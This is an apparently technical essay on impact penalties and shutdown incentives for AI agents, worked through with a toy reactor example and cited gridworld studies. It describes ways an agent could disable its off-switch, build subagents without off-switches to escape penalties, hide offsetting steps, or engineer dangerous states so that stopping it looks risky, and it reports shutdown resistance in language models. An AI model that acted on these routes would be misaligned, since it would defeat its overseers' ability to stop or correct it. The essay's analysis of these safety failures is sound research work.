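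Krakovna and colleagues argued the door case but did not test it in an experiment. Their experiments tested a new way of using the initial baseline, based on tasks that someone might want the agent to do later. After a step of the current task, the method picks a random state of the world as a future goal and considers two hypothetical agents trying to reach it. One starts from the actual state, and the other starts from the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The sooner both could reach the goal, the more extra reward the real agent gets, so it gains nothing from a better starting point than the second agent's.

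With exact calculations, this method caused no interference in the sushi restaurant and no side effects in environments with a vase in the way, a box that could get stuck, or two boxes and two coins to collect. The exact version needed too much memory for a larger puzzle with three boxes. There, a version that estimated the extra reward with a neural network caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. This is good evidence that the initial baseline works for ordinary side effects, at least in small environments. But none of these environments required the agent to create a danger and then remove it.

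The initial baseline is also harder to define when chance plays a part. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the vase alone when the person is about to knock it over, but it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. It therefore needs to know what would have happened on this particular occasion, and an average over all the possibilities is not enough. A simulator can replay the same random events without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

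The old objection to the initial inaction baseline, that the agent will put the rescued vase back on the belt, also still applies. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that neither the starting-state baseline nor the stepwise one gave the agent a reason to do this.

Krakovna and colleagues would use the task reward to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting, giving the agent a reward of 1 for every moment the vase is intact. They consider this reasonable because designers only have to say what the task is meant to achieve, which is much easier than listing everything the agent should avoid.

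The reward still has to be large enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per step for keeping the rescued vase safe, but is penalized 2 points per step because the vase would have broken in the baseline. It then loses 1 point per step overall, so it puts the vase back. A reward of 5 per step would solve this, but the agent would then also accept other damage with a penalty of up to 3 per step if that was the only way to keep the vase intact. Lindner and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. They add that the approach does not suit tasks with no finished state, such as running a chemical plant for a reward that depends on the rate of production.

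In her post, Krakovna also suggested a way to avoid changing the reward. The baseline would reset to the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, with inaction rollouts at each reset to catch delayed effects. This handles both examples. The agent on the belt receives its reward when it removes the vase, so the vase is safe in the new baseline. The robot gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so the old baseline still gives it a reason to close the door.

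It also works for the plant if the reward comes at the end, because the baseline is then the empty land throughout. It fails if the designer forgets about safety and rewards the agent as soon as the reactor produces electricity. The baseline then restarts with a running reactor and no safety systems. With a symmetric measure, the agent has the same reason to let the reactor melt down as it had under the stepwise baseline. Impact penalties are meant to protect people from mistakes in the reward, so a baseline that depends on when the reward arrives is risky. The method also assumes that rewards are rare. If the agent received one at every step, the baseline would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline again.

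### Distance-impact penalties

The methods so far calculate a penalty either once for a whole plan or at each step, which risks overcounting. In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) found a way to penalize the agent at every step while making the total penalty depend only on the agent's final impact.

Their distance-impact penalty is based on the change in the agent's distance from the baseline. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the actual state of the world and the baseline state at time $t$. As Naiff and Goel write the formula, the penalty for the step from $t$ to $t+1$ is

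$$p_t = \gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is positive when the agent moves away from the baseline and negative, like a refund, when it moves back. To find the total over a task of $T$ steps, we discount each penalty by $\gamma^t$ and add them up:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t) = (\gamma d_1 - d_0) + (\gamma^2 d_2 - \gamma d_1) + \dots + (\gamma^T d_T - \gamma^{T-1} d_{T-1})$$

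Every distance except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave $\gamma^T d_T - d_0$. The agent starts at the baseline, so $d_0$ is 0 and the total is $\gamma^T d_T$.

For the plant, the baseline here is the empty land, there is no discounting, and the distance is the difference in the land's value if the agent stops. The distance is 0 at first, 10 after the agent starts the reactor, and 1 after it adds the safety systems. The first step adds 10 to the penalty and the second subtracts 9, so the total is 1. The stepwise symmetric measure takes the absolute value of each change, so it adds the 9 instead of subtracting it.

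The refund also prevents freezing. An agent that discovers a fault after starting the reactor gains 9 points by fixing it, even if the task doesn't reward the fix. The agent is still penalized in full for burning the farm. If it does so at the midpoint, the distances are 0, 10, 10 and 4. The fire adds no penalty when it happens, but it reduces the final refund from 9 to 6, so the total penalty is 4.

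The cancelling works with any baseline, but not every baseline gives a useful result. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the last distance would compare the final state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its last step. The agent could do whatever it liked and then do nothing for one step to bring the total penalty to 0. The designer therefore needs a baseline that does not change with the agent's actions, such as the initial inaction baseline. But this brings back offsetting, because the agent can reduce its total penalty by putting the rescued vase back on the belt, which moves the state closer to the baseline.

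Discounting causes a different problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, a final distance of 10 adds about 8.2 to the total penalty if the task lasts 20 steps, but only about 1.3 if it lasts 200. An agent that has already caused damage can therefore reduce its total penalty by delaying the end of the task. The penalty for each idle step is negative: $-(1-\gamma)d$, or −0.1 in this case. If the task never ends and the distance is bounded, the total shrinks to 0 and the penalty has no effect on which policy is best.

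This is closely related to a known result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, such as rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) recounts a 1999 definition of "potential-based" shaping, in which the extra reward depends on how much some function changes between the old state and the new one. Any other kind of extra reward can make the wrong policy look best in some environment. The potential-based kind is safe because its intermediate terms cancel. Designers who use it don't want the final term to affect the agent's choices, but a distance-impact penalty depends entirely on that term.

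Griffin and colleagues proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. They also worked out how much the choice of penalty affects the agent's behaviour, including when a badly chosen one still leads to the right policy. In various gridworlds, the penalty prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks. It works with model-free algorithms, which learn from experience without building a model of the world. For a task like the plant, the proof is better evidence than the gridworld results, because it covers every route to the final state, including routes through a dangerous midpoint.

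The next table compares the penalties for three cases. Every row uses the invented land values, no discounting and, unless stated otherwise, a symmetric measure.

| How the penalty works | Agent builds a safe plant | Agent also burns the farm | Agent adds safety systems to a reactor someone else left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction rollouts at every step | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Own policy after the action, inaction in the baseline | 10 | 16 | 9 |
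| The same, decrease-only | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Own policy in both branches | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One block for the whole job | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Distance-impact penalty, initial inaction baseline | 1 | 4 | 9 |

In the last column, the agent takes over a reactor that is already running. The initial baseline is already a meltdown, so with a symmetric measure the agent freezes even if the designer scores the whole job at once. The decrease-only version handles all three cases, but it counts gradual damage many times. A decrease-only version of the single block would give 1, 4 and 0 without this repeated counting, but it would not penalize the agent for gaining power.

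### Weighting by the chance of disablement

A penalty that depends only on the final state gives the agent no reason to prefer a safer route. The penalty is 1 whether the agent starts the reactor first or installs the safety systems first, so it will choose the dangerous order if that is even slightly quicker.

The obvious compromise is to weight each outcome by how likely it is, which turns the expected loss from the earlier discussion of how often people stop agents into the penalty itself. If $q$ is the probability that the agent is permanently off after the first step, the penalty is

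$$10q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 9q$$

If $q$ is 1%, the penalty for starting the reactor is 1.09, and the agent builds the plant. Inaction rollouts set this penalty at 10, as if $q$ were 1, while own-policy rollouts set it at 1, as if $q$ were 0.

Even a small $q$ gives the agent a reason to prefer the safer order. If it installs the safety systems first, an interruption leaves an idle plant and land worth 9.5, so the penalty is $0.5q + (1-q)$, or 0.995 when $q$ is 1%. The agent will accept a delay that loses it up to about 0.095 points to avoid the dangerous order. If a meltdown counted as 1,000 instead of 10, the penalty for the dangerous order would be 10.99, and the agent would choose the safer order or refuse.

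For longer jobs, the designer can set a probability that the agent is switched off at each step. Suppose this is 0.1% and the reactor is dangerous for 200 steps. The chance that the agent is switched off while the reactor is dangerous is $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18%, and the penalty is about 2.6. If the designer splits every step in two, the chance per step halves and the total stays almost the same, whereas the sum of the jumps can rise.

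The designer must also measure each outcome's difference from the baseline before averaging. Suppose a plan is equally likely to leave the land worth 20 or 0, and the baseline is 10. The average value is also 10, so a penalty that compared the average with the baseline would be 0. The average difference is 10, so a penalty based on it would much better reflect the risk that the plan destroys all the land's value.

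The method that Krakovna and colleagues tested in 2020 uses a similar weighting. They treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. The extra reward therefore has a weight of $1-\gamma$ at each step before the end and 1 at the end. For a two-step task, the weights after discounting are $1-\gamma$, $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma^2$, which add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the losses of 0, 10 and 1 from the plant, the weighted average is about 1.08, close to the 1.09 above.

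However, their imagined agent starts a new task when the current one ends, rather than switching off, so it may still be able to stop the meltdown. In that case, the loss at the midpoint would be less than 10. To account for the agent being disabled, the simulation would have to keep the world running without it.

An agent trained with a distance-impact penalty could learn the right weighting from experience. If the designer disables the agent in 1% of training runs just after it starts the reactor, and lets each run continue until the damage appears, the average penalty is 1.09 even though $q$ isn't in the formula. The agent learns to act as if $q$ were 0 if nothing interrupts it during training, or if each run ends as soon as it is disabled, before the reactor has melted down.

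If a designer does put $q$ in the formula, this extra weight should cover only events outside the agent's policy, such as a power cut or an operator pressing the off-switch, and not the agent's own mistakes. A robot that lands 98 jumps out of 100 will crash in about 2% of realistic rollouts of its own policy, so the penalty already includes those crashes.

The hardest part is estimating $q$ when the possible damage is very large. If a meltdown counts as 1,000, the penalty is about 2 when $q$ is 0.1% and about 11 when $q$ is 1%. An agent with a reward of 5 would build the plant in the dangerous order in the first case and refuse in the second. Telling these two probabilities apart takes many runs, because even after 300 without an interruption, $q$ could plausibly be as high as 1%.

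## What each fix does to shutdown and delegation

An agent that assumes it will finish its work can take on jobs that an agent with inaction rollouts would refuse. It may also gain a reason to stop people from switching it off before it finishes. The three responses differ most on this second effect.

In the plant example, the penalty is now weighted by the probability $q$ that someone switches the agent off for good just after it starts the reactor. The penalty for the dangerous order is $1 + 9q$. If the agent first disables its off-switch, $q$ becomes 0 and the penalty falls by $9q$ to 1.

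When $q$ is 1%, disabling the switch lowers the penalty by only 0.09 points, and a small penalty for tampering with the switch would outweigh that. But the reduction grows with the size of the possible accident. If a meltdown counts as 1,000, the penalty is 10.99, so an agent with a reward of 5 refuses the job. If the agent disables the switch, the penalty falls to 1 and it can score 4. The weighting that was supposed to make the agent refuse therefore gives it a reason to take away its operator's control.

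Installing the safety systems first removes this reason to disable the switch. An interruption then leaves an idle plant, which changes the land slightly less than a finished one, so the penalty is $1 - 0.5q$, and disabling the switch would raise it to 1. This holds however bad a meltdown would be, because an interruption can't cause one.

In either order, the agent still earns its 5 points only if it finishes the task, so disabling the switch raises its expected task reward by $5q$. Including the change in the penalty, the total gain from disabling the switch is $14q$ in the dangerous order and $4.5q$ in the safe one. Agents without an impact penalty can also resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on incomplete tasks that induce shutdown resistance in some frontier language models.

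The next table gives the penalty for the dangerous order when $q$ is 1%. In the last column, the agent has first built a reliable device that will add the safety systems if the agent stops. The figures leave out any penalty for the act of disabling the switch.

| Penalty | Switch works | Agent has disabled the switch | Device would finish the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction rollouts, symmetric | 19 | 19 | 1 |
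| Safe default, assumed to work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's own plan, scored once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent's own plan, weighted by $q$ | 1.09 | 1 | 1 |

An inaction rollout simulates an agent that does nothing, whether or not anyone can switch it off. Disabling the switch therefore doesn't lower the penalty, but building the device lowers it by 18 points. With the weighted penalty, either action lowers the penalty by the same 0.09 points, so the designer has to make sure that disabling the switch is worse for the agent than building the device.

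A designer can also treat $q$ as a constant that the agent's actions can't change. Disabling the switch then leaves the penalty at $1 + 9q$, and the agent still prefers the safer order. This doesn't help if the agent learns the weighting from interrupted training runs, because there is no $q$ to hold fixed. If the agent can disable the switch during training, it will learn that runs with the switch disabled never end in a meltdown.

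### Turner's off-switch calculation

Symmetric AUP does penalize the act of disabling the switch. In a 2018 example by Turner, an agent stands on the left square of three in a row, and a human can switch it off unless it disables the switch. Each of the three auxiliary goals is to be on a different square. An agent that stays on can achieve any of them, for a value of 1, while an agent that is off gets 0 for all three.

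Suppose the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that the human will try to switch it off. The penalty for disabling the switch is then

$$\frac{1}{3} \cdot \frac{95}{100}\big(|0-1| + |0-1| + |0-1|\big) = \frac{19}{20}$$

Turner divides this by the example's impact budget of 0.5 to get 1.9. The task utility can't exceed 1, so disabling the switch is never worthwhile. The agent also incurs a scaled penalty of 0.1 for switching itself off, because there was a 5% chance the human would have left it on.

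The penalty for disabling the off-switch is much smaller when the agent thinks shutdown is unlikely. In another version, the human needs a turn to take out the switch before pressing it, and the agent at first puts the chance of shutdown at 0.1%. At that point, disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of 0.002. Once the agent sees the human take out the switch, it expects to be shut down soon, and the penalty rises to about 1.9.

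As long as the impact budget $B$ is below 1, an agent loses more than it gains by disabling the switch, even if it does so early, when the penalty is small. If the probability of shutdown is $p$, disabling the switch gains the agent at most $p$ and incurs a penalty of $p/B$. Both shrink at the same rate as $p$ falls, so the penalty is larger at any nonzero $p$.

A larger budget removes this protection. As worked out earlier, Turner's first version of AUP lets the agent build the plant in the dangerous order only if the budget is above 1.9 (the match with the scaled penalty above is a coincidence). With such a budget, the penalty for disabling the switch is at most $1/1.9$, or about 0.53, and the agent could gain as much as 1 by doing it. So any budget that permits the dangerous order is also too large to guarantee that the agent leaves its switch alone.

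The calculation also assumes that the agent correctly predicts what the human will do, and that nothing else goes wrong when the agent stops. Suppose a reactor is running next to the three squares. The agent still can't achieve any of its goals once it is off, so the penalty for disabling the switch is the same. The agent therefore lets the human switch it off, and the reactor melts down.

This may be the right result if the operator knows about the reactor, since the decision is theirs. An operator who doesn't know probably wants something else. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the requirement to accept shutdown to specified circumstances, because the desirable behaviour may differ between circumstances. It also replaces the button with a more general shutdown request and drops the usual rule that an agent must not try to bring about its own shutdown. An agent about to cause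 a catastrophe could then encourage people to stop it.

A shutdown request lets the agent abort the task in an orderly way. But an exception for dangerous moments would give an agent that benefits from staying on a reason to create them. It could start a reactor without safety systems and then truthfully report that stopping now would be dangerous. A designer who allows the exception therefore also needs something like Turner's shutdown-safe requirement, to discourage the agent from entering such states.

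### Protecting the switch or rescuing the reactor

Turner's result depends on penalizing gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested measures that penalize only losses and measures that penalize both in Survival Incentive, a gridworld in which the episode ends before the agent reaches its goal unless it disables an off-switch. Their agents used tabular Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each state. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, reducing random exploration to zero over the first 9,000, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

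With the initial inaction baseline, agents with decrease-only relative reachability or decrease-only AUP disabled the off switch, because staying on counts as a gain and these measures penalize only losses. Agents with the symmetric versions, which also penalize gains, left the switch alone. With the starting-state baseline, all the agents left it alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible.

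The decrease-only failure is fairly convincing because the researchers picked the best of eight penalty weights for each agent, and none was enough to protect the switch. But the same pattern did not appear in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the result depends partly on how the environment represents being switched off.

Krakovna and colleagues reported no results for the stepwise baseline in Survival Incentive, because their rollout code assumed a deterministic environment and Survival Incentive isn't one. Their off-switch test therefore leaves out decrease-only relative reachability with a stepwise baseline, which did well in their other environments. They pointed to Turner and colleagues' experiments for the stepwise baseline.

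This result complicates using a decrease-only measure to prevent freezing. Saving the land and staying switched on are both gains compared with doing nothing, so a measure that treats all gains alike either penalizes saving the land or fails to penalize staying switched on.

A designer could use a decrease-only penalty for changes to the land and a separate penalty for changing the probability that people can switch the agent off. The rescue would then incur no penalty. In the dangerous order, the agent gains $14q$ by disabling the switch, so a penalty of more than 14 times the reduction in that probability would deter it whatever the value of $q$. If a meltdown counts as 1,000, the multiplier has to be above 1,004. These multipliers come only from arithmetic, and to choose one the designer would have to know how bad the worst accident could be.

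Rewarding the agent for as long as its finished work lasts can also undo the protection, as Lindner and colleagues warned. Suppose the agent earns 5 points per step while the rescued vase is intact and loses 2 per step to the penalty under an initial inaction baseline. Its net gain is 3 points per step, so switching it off with 15 steps left loses it 45 points.

If the agent gets a single reward for the rescue, the incentive reverses. The agent has already collected its reward and loses 2 points per step while it is on, so shutdown would save it 30 points. It might try to get itself switched off, or it might put the vase back.

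Both problems arise because scoring ends when the agent stops. If the designer keeps counting rewards and penalties after shutdown, the total is the same whether the agent is on or off, because the vase is just as safe either way. This wouldn't work for an agent that earns its reward by running a chemical plant, because production would stop when the agent did.

### Building something that finishes the job

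The device in the earlier table is an example of what Turner called ex ante offsetting, in which earlier actions set off events that reduce the penalty for later ones. Putting the vase back on the belt is offsetting after the fact. In Turner's example, an agent has a plan that would provoke people into a drastic response. The agent could carry out the plan and incur the penalty for that response, or it could first act to make the response milder.

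Turner hoped to prevent this with intent verification, which checks that every action advances the agent's own goal, but the check works poorly here. It allows the device if the agent's goal is a safe plant, but rejects it if the designer rewards only electricity, which is when people most need the device. The check also depends on dividing behaviour into small actions. If "go to the shop and buy food" counts as one action, the agent can hide an offsetting step inside it.

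Turner also expected AUP to penalize an agent about as much for building a high-impact successor as for being high-impact itself. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, found ways around this penalty in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In Armstrong's gridworld, an agent earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot to a red button, and its value is higher the sooner the agent could do this. The agent can assemble a second robot from three nearby parts.

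With a stepwise baseline and no rollouts, the agent programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the reward by any means. While the agent is building the robot, the quickest way to the red button is still for the agent to walk there, so the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. From then on, the agent does nothing, which is the same as the no-op, so the penalty is always zero whatever the second robot does.

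*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that this works against every deviation measure in a deterministic world. An agent that always does nothing is always in its own baseline state, so there is no deviation to measure.

Inaction rollouts close part of the gap, because they simulate what the second robot does while the agent is idle. In the comments under that post, one participant argued that the agent could then create subagents without penalty only if they achieved none of the auxiliary goals. Another replied that a subagent could still gain new powers, as long as it didn't use them to achieve those goals. For example, it couldn't press the red button, but it could acquire the ability to teleport.

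A safe default needs more care, because it leaves a loophole if the designer uses it in the rollouts but uses a no-op for the baseline. Armstrong's agent can program its subagent to preserve the agent's abilities whenever the agent follows the default, and to act without restriction otherwise. The subagent then preserves those abilities in the simulation but is unrestricted in reality, where the agent does nothing. The designer can prevent this by using the same default for the baseline and the rollouts, as the formula for the plant does, or by using rollouts of the agent's own policy, which make the simulated and actual behaviour the same.

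With the initial inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the agent is penalized for gaining abilities or for losing them. Armstrong's agent can avoid a penalty on gains by building a robot that doesn't take orders from it. The robot passes close to the red button, but the agent can't send it there, so the agent's abilities don't increase. A penalty on losses is harder to avoid. If the agent gives away its only legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself and incurs the penalty, unless the new robot obeys it.

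Armstrong concludes that subagents weaken AUP more than relative reachability, because AUP is meant to limit an agent's power. This matters for shutdown because symmetric AUP protects the off-switch by penalizing gains in power. An agent could leave its own switch alone and build a second robot without one. In the most extreme case, the agent builds a robot around itself that obeys it only in circumstances that will never occur.

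Even without a second robot, the agent can restrict its own future actions, for example by making itself unable to turn while walking. It can then pass close to the red button without gaining the ability to reach it.

Penalties based on the state of the world are more robust. If the designer measures the value of the land against the initial inaction baseline, the penalty is the same whether the agent or its device burns down the farm. But this baseline brings back offsetting, and someone has to specify which features of the world matter.

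### When handing over makes the task safer

Sometimes the agent builds a subagent because the penalty on ordinary work is too high. In the same discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a commenter connected subagents with the car on the winding road. A stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalize the agent for each turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road. If a subagent drives, the agent can avoid those penalties by doing nothing.

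Suppose an intact car is worth 10, a wrecked one is worth 0, and a car that nobody steers leaves the road after three steps. Each correction delays the simulated crash by one step. With a symmetric measure and the discounted average over later steps, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty for one correction is

$$10 \times (0.9^2 - 0.9^3) = 0.81$$

Building a device that takes over the steering prevents the crash altogether, for a single penalty of $10 \times 0.9^2 = 8.1$. The device is therefore cheaper on any trip that needs more than ten corrections. (If the agent also discounted its future penalties at 0.9, steering by itself would always remain slightly cheaper.)

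Letting the device drive could be an improvement, because the car would no longer depend on the agent. It could also leave the passengers with a driver they can't stop. To tell which is the case, the designer can ask what happens if people stop only the agent, and what happens if they also stop everything it has built.

| What will make the reactor safe | Agent alone stops | Everything it built stops too |
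|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | Meltdown | Meltdown |
| A second agent that adds the safety systems | Safe plant | Meltdown |
| Control rods that drop into the core when power fails | Reactor shuts down | Reactor shuts down |
| A second agent without an off-switch | Safe plant | Nobody can do this |

Inaction rollouts test only the first kind of stop, so they rate the second agent and the control rods as almost equally safe. The second agent helps if the first one crashes, but not if the operator distrusts both and cuts the power to the site. The penalty has fallen from 19 to 1 even though the danger has moved to another machine.

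The control rods make the work safer in both cases because they don't need anything to keep running. Because they do only one thing, it is probably acceptable for people to have no way to stop them from dropping, but a second agent that could go on to build more plants should have an off-switch.

A designer could add the second kind of stop to the simulation by switching off the agent's creations along with the agent, even if no one could do this in reality. With a second agent as the only backup, the land's values would again be 10, 0 and 9, for a penalty of 19. With the control rods, if an idle plant leaves the land worth 9.5, the values would be 10, 9.5 and 9, for a penalty of 1, so the agent would have a reason to choose the rods.

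The difficulty is deciding what counts as one of the agent's creations. Armstrong points out that the second robot could be as simple as a boulder the agent sets rolling. Momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the red button, and a program keeps the robot from turning towards it, so it is hard to define "subagent" to cover only one of them. A simulation that stopped everything the agent had touched would also stop the safety systems.

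### Recent work on low impact and shutdown

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) combines low impact with acceptance of shutdown. The agent's score has five parts, weighted far enough apart that safety takes priority over the task. From highest to lowest priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing the task. The low-impact part adapts AUP for an agent that is unsure what state the world is in.

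Any change in the probability that the off-switch works has its own penalty. This resembles the separate penalty suggested above, although Nayebi's AUP term is still symmetric. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single-decision game always waits for approval and preserves the switch. For longer games, the paper gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the five parts imperfectly.

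Nayebi's proofs don't cover tasks that are dangerous to interrupt. The no-op in the AUP penalty leaves the world exactly as it is, so for a moving car, the agent's action is compared with a car frozen in place, not with one leaving the road. In the model, shutdown leads to a final state after which nothing changes, so a reactor can't melt down three weeks later. The designer could give that state a low value when a reactor is running, but a separate guarantee that people end up better off assumes that switching the agent off immediately has an expected value of at least zero. A shutdown that causes a meltdown would violate that assumption.

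An agent of this kind would accept shutdown next to a running reactor, because it puts approval and the off-switch ahead of its task. It is less clear whether it would warn the operator, since Nayebi notes that a truthful message can still omit crucial information. The agent's main reason to mention the reactor would come from the task score, which has the lowest priority. Even that reason would exist only if the designer had given a low value to being off while the reactor was running.

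Waiting for approval also works badly for continuous control. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres if a person takes one second to answer. Nayebi focuses mainly on language-model assistants and describes the extension to robotic control as ongoing work.

The low-impact part is also strict. In the single-decision proof, even the smallest possible AUP penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain from the task. Taken literally, this would rule out a safe plant that lowered the land's value from 10 to 9, if the auxiliary goals depended on the land.

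*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) addresses the incentive to reject shutdown that comes from the task reward. The agent estimates how much it would have earned by rejecting a shutdown signal, and receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects, plus a bonus for accepting. In a gridworld where the agent had to reach a goal square, it accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one test and 92% in another. The signal came only about 90% of the time, so these rates are close to the maximum.

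The same method could remove the $5q$ that the plant-building agent gains by staying on. But the bonus for accepting shutdown doesn't depend on what the agent leaves behind, so the agent would accept just as readily while the reactor is running as before it starts. Preventing the meltdown would still require a backup or an order of work that is safe to interrupt.

On delegation, Nayebi requires every agent the first one creates to have the same five-part score. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, had already proposed that an agent should build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that meet the 2015 paper's requirements, including this one, but also describes a case where such an agent is less willing to accept correction than people would want.

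Inheritance is hard to check after someone has tampered with an agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the rules, although people can check a limited number of steps efficiently. The inheritance rule also depends on recognizing that the agent has created another one. In Nayebi's model, creating an agent is an action labelled "spawn". Armstrong's agent instead assembles three parts and programs the result, so the rule would not cover the new robot unless someone had already classified that assembly as creating an agent.
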